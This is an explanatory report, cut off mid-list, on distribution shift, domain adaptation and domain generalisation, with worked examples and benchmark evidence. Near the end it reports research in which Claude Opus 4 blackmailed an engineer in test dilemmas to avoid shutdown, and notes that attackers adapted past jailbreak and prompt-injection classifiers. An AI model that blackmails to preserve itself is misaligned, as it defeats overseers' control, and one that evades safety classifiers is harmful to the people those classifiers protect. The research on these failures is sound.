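# Domain adaptation and domain generalisation: access to target data and the failure of the i.i.d. assumption in deployment

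## Domains, error and the i.i.d. assumption

Domain adaptation and domain generalisation are branches of machine learning that address differences between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a hospital may train a classifier on its own scans and pass it on to another hospital, or a company may train a spam filter on its current users' mail and then use it for a new user. In domain adaptation, the developer has some data from the place where the model will be used, while in domain generalisation the developer has none. Both fields exist because the standard theory of machine learning assumes there is no such difference. Its guarantees cover models used on the same kind of data, in a strict statistical sense, as they were trained on. This is called the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption.

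### Domains and risk

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines a domain as a distribution D over inputs paired with a labelling function f that gives each input a number between 0 and 1. This sense of "domain" is unrelated to the domain of a function. In the paper's example of a spam filter, the inputs are messages, D describes how often each message arrives, and f(x) is the probability that a reader would label message x as spam. If all readers agree about a message, f(x) is 0 or 1. If seven readers in ten would label a newsletter as spam, f(x) is 0.7. The labelling rule can therefore be noisy, and this noise is part of the domain.

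A source domain supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain is where people will use and judge the model. For the spam filter, the source is the pooled mail of current users and the target is the inbox of one new user. The pooled mail should help because people mostly agree about what spam is, but no two users receive the same messages. Ben-David and colleagues describe the same situation in language processing, where labelled text comes from only a few genres because labelling is expensive, but people want to use the system on other genres.

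Since a domain is a pair, two domains can differ in either part. Two hospitals are different domains if they see different patients, even if their doctors diagnose identically, or if they see identical patients but their doctors diagnose differently.

In the two-class problems that most of this theory treats, a model is a function h that answers 0 or 1 for every input. Its risk on a domain is its expected error there. For the source domain, with input distribution D_S and labelling function f_S, the risk is

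ε_S(h) = E |h(x) − f_S(x)|, where x is a random draw from D_S,

and ε_T(h) is the same quantity for the target. In words: pick an input at random from the domain and ask how likely the model's answer is to be wrong. If the filter flags the newsletter, |1 − 0.7| = 0.3, and the filter is wrong for three readers in ten. No filter can do better than that on this message, so a noisy domain has a floor under its risk.

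A developer cannot compute a risk directly, because that would require the whole distribution, but can compute the empirical risk, which is the average error on a finite set of labelled examples. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, among the available models, the one with the lowest average error on the pooled training data. It is the ordinary way to train a model; Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call it "ubiquitous". When the training data come from several places, ERM combines them and ignores where each example came from.

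### The two halves of the i.i.d. assumption

ERM makes sense only if the average loss on the training set approximates the risk in the domain that matters reasonably well. The i.i.d. assumption justifies this approximation by holding that training, test and deployment examples are all drawn independently from the same distribution. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the deployment distribution, and data from a distribution other than the training one are "out-of-distribution" (OOD).

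The i.i.d. assumption remains the default in machine learning. Ben-David and colleagues wrote in 2010 that most machine-learning research, theoretical and empirical, assumed a single fixed distribution. In *Lecture notes*, Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) call this the main assumption of statistical learning theory and adopt it, acknowledging that their notes therefore leave out distribution shift. Arjovsky and colleagues repeat a more critical description of it, "the big lie in machine learning", which they credit to the researcher Zoubin Ghahramani.

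Independence and identical distribution can fail separately. Independence means that knowing one example gives no extra information about another. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates its failure with four imaginary people and a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten records. If the developer splits the forty records at random, the model trains on records from every person in the test set. It can learn that 0.4 metres per second is the pace of a healthy person, and it scores 100%. If the developer keeps all of each person's records on one side of the split, accuracy drops to roughly 50%, the level expected by chance.

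The effect is large in real data too. Saeb and colleagues took phone-sensor recordings of 30 people doing six everyday activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs, and trained a random forest (a committee of decision trees) to tell the activities apart. When they split the records at random, the measured error was about 2%, however many people the data covered. When they split by person, the error fell from 27% with data from only two people to about 7% with data from all 30 and more people in each training set. The random split violates independence but not identical distribution, because it puts much the same mix of people on both sides. This mistake is common. Saeb and colleagues also reviewed studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and almost half had split by record.

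The other half, "identically distributed", fails whenever the new examples come from a different distribution, however carefully someone sampled them. A random sample of the new user's mail is independent, but its distribution differs from that of the training mail.

Splitting data by subject can make the training and test sets independent but leave them with different distributions. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation predicts long term survival in Gottingen minipigs* studied 24 animals, with three blood samples from each. The researchers trained on 22 animals and tested on the other two, so no animal appeared in both sets, but two animals can easily be untypical of the other 22. The researchers consider it best practice to split both by record and by animal, because in their view the first overestimates a model's performance and the second underestimates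 it. But when Saeb and colleagues checked both methods against new simulated subjects, splitting by person gave an estimate close to the true error, while splitting by record gave one far below it. This is a good reason to give the split by person more weight when a model is meant for new patients.

### What a held-out test set guarantees

When both halves hold, a modest test set is worth a great deal. Suppose a developer has fixed a model and then draws n fresh labelled examples. On each one the model is either right or wrong, so the measured error is an average of n independent zeros and ones, and the expected value of that average is the model's true risk. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray. In the form that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives for averages of this kind, it reads

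P( |measured error − true error| ≥ t ) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for the margin gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With n = 10,000 examples, t = √(3.69 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, so the measured error lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error with at least 95% probability. With 1,000 examples the margin is 4.3 points. Halving the margin requires four times as much data.

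The formula does not include the model's size, how the model works or the kind of input. But the result holds only under certain conditions, and each of them can fail.

One is that the developer fixed the model before drawing the test examples. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates the problem with a crowd of archers. If each archer shoots once and the one with the best shot goes to a competition, a larger crowd makes it more likely that some poor archer wins the place by luck. ERM selects models the same way, which is why error on the training set is a poor guide to risk. The guarantee still holds for a model selected from a finite list, but with a wider margin. Zhao's version for a finite class of models replaces ln 40 with the logarithm of 40 times the number of candidates. With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, the margin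 grows from 1.4 points to 3.0, and it then covers all million at once. For large neural networks, the comparable worst-case bounds are often too loose to be useful, so developers fall back on testing a fixed model on held-out data.

The test examples must also be independent. The 10,000 examples might be 100 records from each of 100 people, with the model getting either all or none of each person's records right. The test set would then carry no more information than 100 independent examples, and the correct margin would be 13.6 points.

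The last condition matters most for what follows. The only true error in the inequality is the risk on the distribution that the test set came from. Ten thousand test messages from current users determine ε_S to within 1.4 points but place no bound on ε_T. Ten million would not bound it either, because a larger test set only narrows the margin around the source risk. Zhao writes the deployment risk as the training-distribution risk plus a term for the change in distribution. A developer cannot estimate that term from a held-out source sample.

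This can go wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. *Dive into Deep Learning*, an online textbook, describes an example in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*. A startup wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had blood from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it collected its healthy samples from university students. The textbook's authors told the company that a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. Testing on a held-out portion of the same samples would have confirmed the near-perfect score, and Hoeffding's inequality would have held, but only for the task of telling sick older men from healthy young ones.

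Ordinary practice hides the problem because developers usually shuffle one dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, which makes the two sets alike. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Data encountered in deployment have not been mixed to match the training set. Shuffling also destroys the record of how the data vary between writers, which would show which patterns are stable.

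### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y factorises in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y).

The usual names for distribution shift specify which factor changes and which stays fixed. The everyday examples below all come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. For example, a developer trains a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, and its users give it cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon of a cat is still "cat", so in the notation of Ben-David and colleagues, only the input distribution D has changed, not the labelling function f.

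In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs for each label, stays the same. For example, a disease may become more common without its symptoms changing.

In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. For example, the name for soft drinks varies across regions of the United States, so a system that names drinks must give different answers for the same drink depending on where it is used.

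These categories overlap. Suppose that a symptom appears in 80% of people with a disease and in 10% of people without it. If 1% of the population has the disease, Bayes' rule gives a person with the symptom a 7.5% chance of being ill. If 10% of the population has it, the chance is 47%. This is pure label shift, since the symptom rates among ill and healthy people have not changed, yet the probability of the label given the input has risen sixfold. That probability is unaffected only when every input has a single certain label, and in that case the same change can count as both label shift and covariate shift.

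The textbook's rule of thumb is to assume covariate shift when the inputs cause the labels, and label shift when the labels cause the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. Zhao's warning that naming a shift doesn't show it has occurred seems right. Calling a change "covariate shift" means claiming that f has stayed the same, and a developer without target labels usually can't check this directly.

### The colour-and-shape example

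A small artificial problem illustrates these ideas. It is a simplified version of Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built by tinting handwritten digits red or green. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) introduced this version, which replaces the image with two yes-or-no features.

Every object has a label, 1 or 0, and the two labels are equally common. Every object also has a shape, round or square, and a colour, red or green. Round and red are the features that go with label 1; square and green go with label 0. Neither feature is fully reliable:

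- Shape matches the label 75% of the time in every domain.
- Colour matches the label 90% of the time in the source domain and 10% of the time in the target domain.

Given the label, shape and colour are independent. For an object with a known label, finding that its shape is the wrong one does not change the odds that its colour is wrong too. (This is independence between two features of one object. The "independent" in "i.i.d." is about separate objects, and within each domain that holds as well.)

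Colour is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the source domain but not reliably elsewhere. Shape gives a 25% error because Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to make colour the stronger signal in training.

These numbers specify both parts of each domain. The distribution D is the share of each kind of object, and the labelling function f is the chance that an object of that kind has label 1.

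| Object | Share of source | Chance of label 1 in source | Share of target | Chance of label 1 in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round, red | 35% | 96.4% | 15% | 25% |
| Round, green | 15% | 25% | 35% | 96.4% |
| Square, red | 15% | 75% | 35% | 3.6% |
| Square, green | 35% | 3.6% | 15% | 75% |

In the first row, for example, an object in the source is round, red and labelled 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.3375, and round, red and labelled 0 with probability 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0125. The total probability of a round, red object is therefore 0.35, and 96.4% of these objects (0.3375 / 0.35) are labelled 1.

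Half of all objects are round and half are red in both domains, so the inputs differ only in how often each combination of shape and colour occurs. The label frequencies stay the same, but the labelling function changes in every row, so this is concept shift combined with a change in the input distribution.

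## Why the i.i.d. assumption fails in deployment

The two domains in the colour-and-shape example differ by design, but differences in real deployments are usually unintended. They can come from how developers collected the data, the passage of time, a new place or instrument, people's responses to the model, or the model's own outputs.

### Where the differences come from

Training data often contain traces of decisions that people will not yet have made when they use the model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the marks predicted cancer very well in the training images. The marks will be missing when doctors use the model to help them make that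 judgement. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a similar problem in a set of chest X-rays, where many images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relied on the tube would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

Data also go out of date. WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, includes a task of classifying satellite images. The training images for this task date from 2002 to 2013, and the test images from 2016 to 2018 (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021, *Accuracy on the Line*).

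Other WILDS tasks involve new places and instruments. One uses photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, which differ in angle, lighting and background, and tests on photographs from cameras absent from the training set. Another uses slides of breast-cancer tissue from several hospitals, which stain and photograph tissue differently. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia successfully in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there, but it had learned little about pneumonia itself.

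Sometimes people change their inputs in response to the model. Many companies use classifiers to block malicious prompts to language models, such as "jailbreaks", which try to get around a model's safety training, and "prompt injections", which are instructions hidden in an email or web page that the model reads. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) cites work in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to them. A deliberate shift like this is worse than an accidental one because attackers look for inputs that the model gets wrong.

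Finally, a model's outputs can affect its later inputs. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn rewards. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos et al., 2026) describes how a program that learns from recorded data may then choose actions that the recordings barely cover. The program then receives different data because it behaves differently, even though the environment hasn't changed. Chatbots have a milder version of this problem, since each answer becomes part of the input for the next one.

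In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue that the i.i.d. assumption is "broken beyond repair" for evaluating generative models. They add that the set of possible texts is so vast that asking whether two distributions over it are equal is arguably meaningless. Their main argument is that people want generative models to handle tasks unlike those in their training data, so test tasks should deliberately differ from that data. They therefore recommend competitions with new tasks, which also reduce the risk that test questions have leaked into the training data.

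The argument about novelty is convincing if the evaluator cares about novelty. The argument about feedback is weaker, because the guarantee for a held-out test requires only that the test examples be independent draws from the distribution of interest, whatever the model was trained on. A company could sample whole conversations at random from its current traffic, have people grade them, and obtain a valid estimate of the chatbot's error rate on that traffic. The dependence between answers within a conversation wouldn't matter, because each conversation would count as one test example. The estimate would stop being valid when the traffic changed. Sculley and colleagues also concede that in traditional machine learning, deployed systems have often violated the assumption "with only modest harm", which any account of deployment failures has to explain.

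### From a lapsed guarantee to a higher error

The usual explanation of out-of-distribution failure starts from a limit of Hoeffding's inequality, which uses a held-out test to bound a model's error only on the distribution that supplied the test examples. If the target domain has a different distribution, the developer has no guarantee about the error there, which could be higher than the source error, equal to it or lower. To conclude that the model will do worse, we also need the premise that it relies on something that has changed and that the change makes its answers wrong more often.

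A little algebra makes this precise. When there are finitely many kinds of input, the change in a model's risk splits exactly into two sums over the inputs x:

ε_T(h) − ε_S(h) = Σ [D_T(x) − D_S(x)] · |h(x) − f_S(x)| + Σ D_T(x) · [|h(x) − f_T(x)| − |h(x) − f_S(x)|].

The first sum measures the effect of changes in input frequency, and is positive if the target contains more of the inputs on which the model already did badly. The second measures the effect of changes in the labelling rule, and is positive if the new labels disagree with the model's answers more than the old ones did. Both sums depend on the model h, so the same shift can harm one model but not another.

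In the colour-and-shape example, suppose the developer has unlimited source data but no target data. The best classifier gives each kind of object its more likely source label, which is 1 for red objects and 0 for green ones, regardless of shape. The table compares its errors with those of a classifier that ignores colour and predicts 1 for round objects and 0 for square ones.

| Object | Colour rule, error in source | Colour rule, error in target | Shape rule, error in source | Shape rule, error in target |
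|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round, red | 3.6% | 75% | 3.6% | 75% |
| Round, green | 25% | 96.4% | 75% | 3.6% |
| Square, red | 25% | 96.4% | 75% | 3.6% |
| Square, green | 3.6% | 75% | 3.6% | 75% |
| All objects | 10% | 90% | 25% | 25% |

The colour rule scores 90% on held-out source data and 10% on the target, which is much worse than guessing. The shape rule scores 75% on both. A developer who compared the two on held-out source data would choose the colour rule because it is more accurate there.

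For the colour rule, the first sum is 8.6 percentage points and the second is 71.4, so most of the 80-point rise comes from the change in labels. For the shape rule, the sums are +28.6 and −28.6 points, so they cancel and its risk stays the same, even though the labelling function has changed for every kind of object. The target contains more of the objects on which the shape rule used to fail, but the labels of those objects now match the rule more often.

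More source data would not help, because the colour rule already minimises the true source risk. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves more generally that a model can minimise the true risk on one distribution, perform almost perfectly there, and still fail on another. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reports that learning spurious features can lower a regression model's error on new data from the training distribution. This benefit does not carry over to data in which the spurious feature is no longer correlated with the real one.

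Trained models behave much as the calculation predicts. A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a similar task, in which colour matched the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test domain. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, ERM's training accuracy rose towards 99% and its accuracy in the test domain fell to 14%. A model that used only shape stayed near 85% in both domains. A rule that used only colour would have scored 2% in the test domain at p = 0.98, so the ERM model was presumably still using shape for some objects.

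### Shortcuts and underspecification

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues introduced the term "shortcut learning". They sort decision rules into three nested groups: rules that work on the training data, those that also work on an i.i.d. test set, and those that also work on systematically different data. A shortcut is a rule that works on the i.i.d. test set but fails on the systematically different data.

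In one demonstration, a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between location and class, its accuracy fell to chance, showing that it had learned the location and ignored the shape. Testing on similar pictures cannot distinguish between at least three rules that solve the original task: look at the shape, look at the location, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.

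The training data also doesn't show that classifying by location is wrong. Geirhos and colleagues say that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". People usually have a firm view, but the network has no access to it. They also argue that larger datasets don't remove the problem, because systematic biases remain in them. For example, if cows usually stand on grass, most cows in a million additional photographs will also be on grass.

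D'Amour and colleagues distinguished structural failures from other failures, which the shortcut account had not clearly done. In a structural failure, the best possible source classifier has to use the spurious feature. The ink marks are an example, because the doctors who drew them may have had information that was missing from the image. The colour-and-shape example is another, because no classifier can reach 90% accuracy in the source without using colour.

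The other kind of failure is underspecification, where a training procedure could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out source data. Suppose that in the example, shape matched the label 90% of the time in both domains, instead of 75%. The colour rule and the shape rule would then both score 90% in the source, and no rule could do better, because both labels would be equally likely whenever the two features disagreed. ERM could return either rule, but in the target the shape rule would score 90% and the colour rule 10%.

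In such a case the result can depend on seemingly unimportant details such as the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in the kind of deep-learning systems that companies use in production, for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices like the seed, checked that all of them did equally well on source data, and then ran "stress tests" on specially chosen inputs. In every application, the models behaved differently on these tests. If the failures had been purely structural, all the models should have shown the same defects.

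In a structural failure, the developer must give up some source accuracy to get a model that works in the target domain. If the problem is instead underspecified, a model that works in the target domain is already among those that fit the source data best, and the developer only needs a way to identify it. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this need not reduce source accuracy.

### Evidence from larger systems

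Even a careful attempt to reproduce a distribution can fail. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that was for years the main benchmark in computer vision. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but Miller and colleagues report that small differences in collection were enough to change the accuracy of existing models substantially. The models kept almost the same ranking on the new photographs. Sculley and colleagues were surprised by this, and take it as evidence that the main problem was not overfitting to the original test set, which researchers had worried about after years of competing on it. A slight shift in the data is therefore the more likely cause of the change in accuracy.

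The results on the hospital task in WILDS are more alarming. Miller and colleagues trained many models to detect tumour tissue and tested them on slides from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Underspecification would produce this pattern. A developer would see several models with the same excellent score on the source hospitals and have no way of knowing which of them had learned to recognise tumours.

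Fomin's study of malicious-prompt classifiers is a recent example from AI security. Fomin assembled about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious, and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. The main measure was AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

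Standard cross-validation mixes all the datasets, splits the prompts into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then tested on each dataset after training only on the others. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the chance of ranking a pair of prompts the wrong way round rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Pooling the scores may exaggerate the fall somewhat, because a different classifier scores each held-out dataset and the scores may not share a scale. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by widely varying amounts. It dropped from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset and only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

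One possible explanation for the gap is that the probes had learned to recognise the datasets. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to classify a prompt correctly. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features replaced them. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies changed accuracy on the held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, so none came close to closing it. The study shows that the error rises on new datasets, but what the probes rely on remains partly unknown. It also does not cover attackers who adapt to the classifier,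 against whom the results would probably be worse.

The same pattern appears when a developer wants good behaviour to generalise. Anthropic tests its Claude models in fictional dilemmas where a harmful act would serve the model's goal. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, and traces the problem largely to safety training that did not cover such situations. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats, while the dilemmas gave the model tools and let it act on its own.

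Training a model on cases like those in a test can improve its test results without improving its behaviour in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the test cases and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused the harmful option. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also contained reasoning about ethics and values, it fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data, to about 1%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

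A quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, worked better. About 3 million tokens of it reduced misbehaviour on the tests as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and it also improved the audit results. Distance between distributions alone can't easily explain this, since the advice data were further from the test than the test-like dilemmas were. The result makes sense if what matters is which rule the model learns. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice data taught ethical reasoning, while the test-like dilemmas mostly taught correct answers, though they admit that they do not fully understand why their methods work.

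There is also evidence that such transfer is fragile. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from a similar approach. Training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI affected behaviour in situations close to the training material, but the difference faded in less similar ones, and in tests of models acting as agents, the training had no distinguishable effect. The two companies used different models and documents, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they suggest that how far good behaviour carries over depends on the details of the data.

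### How much does the broken assumption explain?

The data a deployed model receives are always changing, which violates the i.i.d. assumption, but not every change makes the model fail. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe a harmless shift and a harmful one in the same hospital data. They trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, and its performance dropped little or not at all when they tested it on each later half-year. They then trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients of other ages, and its performance fell clearly. Performing well under one shift is also not good evidence that a model will perform well under another. Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of reinforcement-learning methods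 depended on which part of the environment had changed.

Breaking the i.i.d. assumption therefore doesn't always cause failure, and a model can also fail when the assumption holds. A test score is an average, so a model can be 99% accurate while getting every case wrong in a group that makes up 1% of the inputs. If the deployment data contain the same 1%, the i.i.d. assumption holds and the model still fails everyone in that group. The remedy is to report accuracy for each group, provided the developer knows which groups to look at and has enough examples of each.

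The rare cases that a model gets wrong in the source are often the same cases it gets wrong after a shift, when they are more common. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scored images by how confusing they were for a model, and found that test sets from other distributions contained more of the confusing images. This was a major source of the drop in accuracy, and it corresponds to the first sum in the formula above. In the colour-and-shape example, objects whose shape and colour point to different labels make up 30% of the source and 70% of the target. The colour rule already gets 25% of them wrong in the source, against 3.6% of the others. Their larger share in the target accounts for the 8.6 points, and the developer could have anticipated this loss by examining the source errors carefully. The other 71.4 points come from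 labels that changed, so they could not have been predicted from any amount of source data.

The regularity that Miller and colleagues call "accuracy on the line" is a more serious challenge. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on the source against its accuracy on a shifted test set. After they rescaled the axes to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For ImageNet and its 2019 re-collection, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models, and for the WILDS satellite images it accounted for 98.4%. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more source data only moved it along the line.

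The linear relationship between source and target accuracy doesn't restore the lost guarantee. The line usually lies below the diagonal, so accuracy still falls, and nobody can draw it without labelled data from the target. It also has exceptions, including the hospital slides and some artificial image corruptions. If the relationship were universal, improving source accuracy would also improve target accuracy. It would also suggest that spurious features matter little, because a model that gains source accuracy by exploiting them should lose accuracy elsewhere.

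In the colour-and-shape example, the line slopes downward instead. A model that follows colour on a random fraction q of objects and shape on the rest has a source accuracy of 75 + 15q per cent and a target accuracy of 75 − 65q per cent. As q increases, target accuracy falls by 4.3 points for every point gained in the source. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that, for linear classifiers, noisy data combined with irrelevant features can produce large errors out of distribution, and show that source and target accuracy can then become negatively correlated. Noise matters in the example too. If shape matched the label 95 per cent of the time instead of 75 per cent, it would be the stronger signal in the source, and ERM would follow it and score 95 per cent in both domains.

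Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the popular benchmarks can't be used to determine which of these pictures is typical of deployment. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined, including some from WILDS and from DomainBed, another widely used suite, still showed accuracy on the line. A high score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model would still perform well without a spurious feature. They recommend building tests around naturally occurring events, such as a pandemic, that break the usual correlations.

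Averages can also hide groups of related examples on which higher source accuracy goes with lower target accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for such groups and found some that contained more than half of the test set. Because the method looks for this pattern, finding a few small groups would mean little, but groups of that size are harder to dismiss.

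The criticism of the benchmarks seems right, but it supports only a limited conclusion. Performance on tests that never reverse a spurious correlation isn't evidence that models would cope with a reversal. But we also can't conclude that reversals are common from tests chosen because they contain one. Reversals did occur in the medical cases, and source data alone would not have exposed them. A developer therefore needs some information about the target domain to find out whether a particular deployment has the same problem.

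## What target data each setting allows

Researchers sort methods for handling distribution shift by what the developer has from the target domain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls each combination of available resources and deployment conditions a "setting". It warns that the names of settings fluctuate, and advises comparing methods by the data they actually use. Four questions cover most of the differences:

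- How many source domains are there?
- Can the learner use inputs from the target domain?
- Can it use labels for those inputs?
- When does it get them?

The table answers these questions for eight settings. In the last column, hospital A has a model that diagnoses a disease from scans, and hospital B wants to use it.

| Setting | Source domains | Target inputs | Target labels | When | What hospital B hands over |
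|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary i.i.d. learning | One, which is also the target | Yes | Yes | Before deployment | Nothing, because the model stays at hospital A |
| Supervised domain adaptation | One or more | Yes | Yes, usually few | Before deployment | Scans with diagnoses |
| Semi-supervised domain adaptation | One or more | Yes | For a few of the inputs | Before deployment | Many scans, a few with diagnoses |
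| Unsupervised domain adaptation | One or more | Yes | No | Before deployment | Scans without diagnoses |
| Source-free adaptation | One or more, but only the trained model remains | Yes | Usually no | After source training, before deployment | Nothing, if B adapts the model itself |
| Test-time adaptation | One or more, usually only through the trained model | Yes, as they arrive | No | During use | Nothing in advance; the model updates on B's patients |
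| Domain generalisation, several sources | Two or more | No | No | Never | Nothing |
| Domain generalisation, single source | One | No | No | Never | Nothing |

Papers define "domain adaptation" differently. *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (Yang, Soltan and Clifton, 2022) uses it for retraining a model on labelled patient data from a new hospital. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reserves it for unlabelled target data. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) does the same and calls the labelled case "fine-tuning". *Learning to Generalize Across Domains on Single Test Samples* (Xiao, Zhen and colleagues, 2022) allows both. From here on, this report uses the term for both cases and adds "supervised", "semi-supervised" or "unsupervised" to specify what target labels are available.

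There is similar confusion about when a method may use target data. Definitions of domain generalisation usually exclude target data "during training", as *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) does. That wording doesn't rule out using target data afterwards, so Xiao and colleagues count test-time adaptation as a form of domain generalisation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses "test-time adaptation" broadly, to include adapting to a whole target dataset before making predictions. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) limits the term to online updates and treats source-free adaptation separately. The table follows this narrower usage. It also separates test-time adaptation from domain generalisation, because a model that changes in response to target inputs has used target data.

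### Moving a model between hospitals

The settings also differ in how much effort it takes to obtain the target data. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, point out that hospitals accumulate unlabelled tissue slides in their normal work, while labelling them takes painstaking effort by expert pathologists. Hospital B could therefore supply data for unsupervised adaptation with much less effort than for supervised adaptation.

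Most unsupervised methods train on both hospitals' data at once, so someone still has to bring the data together. *A Roadmap for Boosting Model Generalizability for Predicting Hospital Encounters for Asthma* notes that health care systems are seldom willing to share raw data. Source-free adaptation avoids this obstacle because hospital A sends only its model, which hospital B adapts on its own computers. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) also describe a stricter version in *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation*, in which hospital A contributes nothing and hospital B starts from a general-purpose model.

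Yang and colleagues tested several of these options with real hospitals. At four NHS trusts (groups of hospitals in England), they trained neural networks to predict from vital signs and blood tests which emergency patients had COVID-19. They then used each trust's model at the other trusts in three ways:

- They applied the model "as-is".
- They reset its threshold, the score above which it predicts COVID-19, using labelled patients from the new trust. The aim was to detect 85% of cases.
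- They retrained the whole network on half of the new trust's labelled training data, and then set the threshold in the same way.

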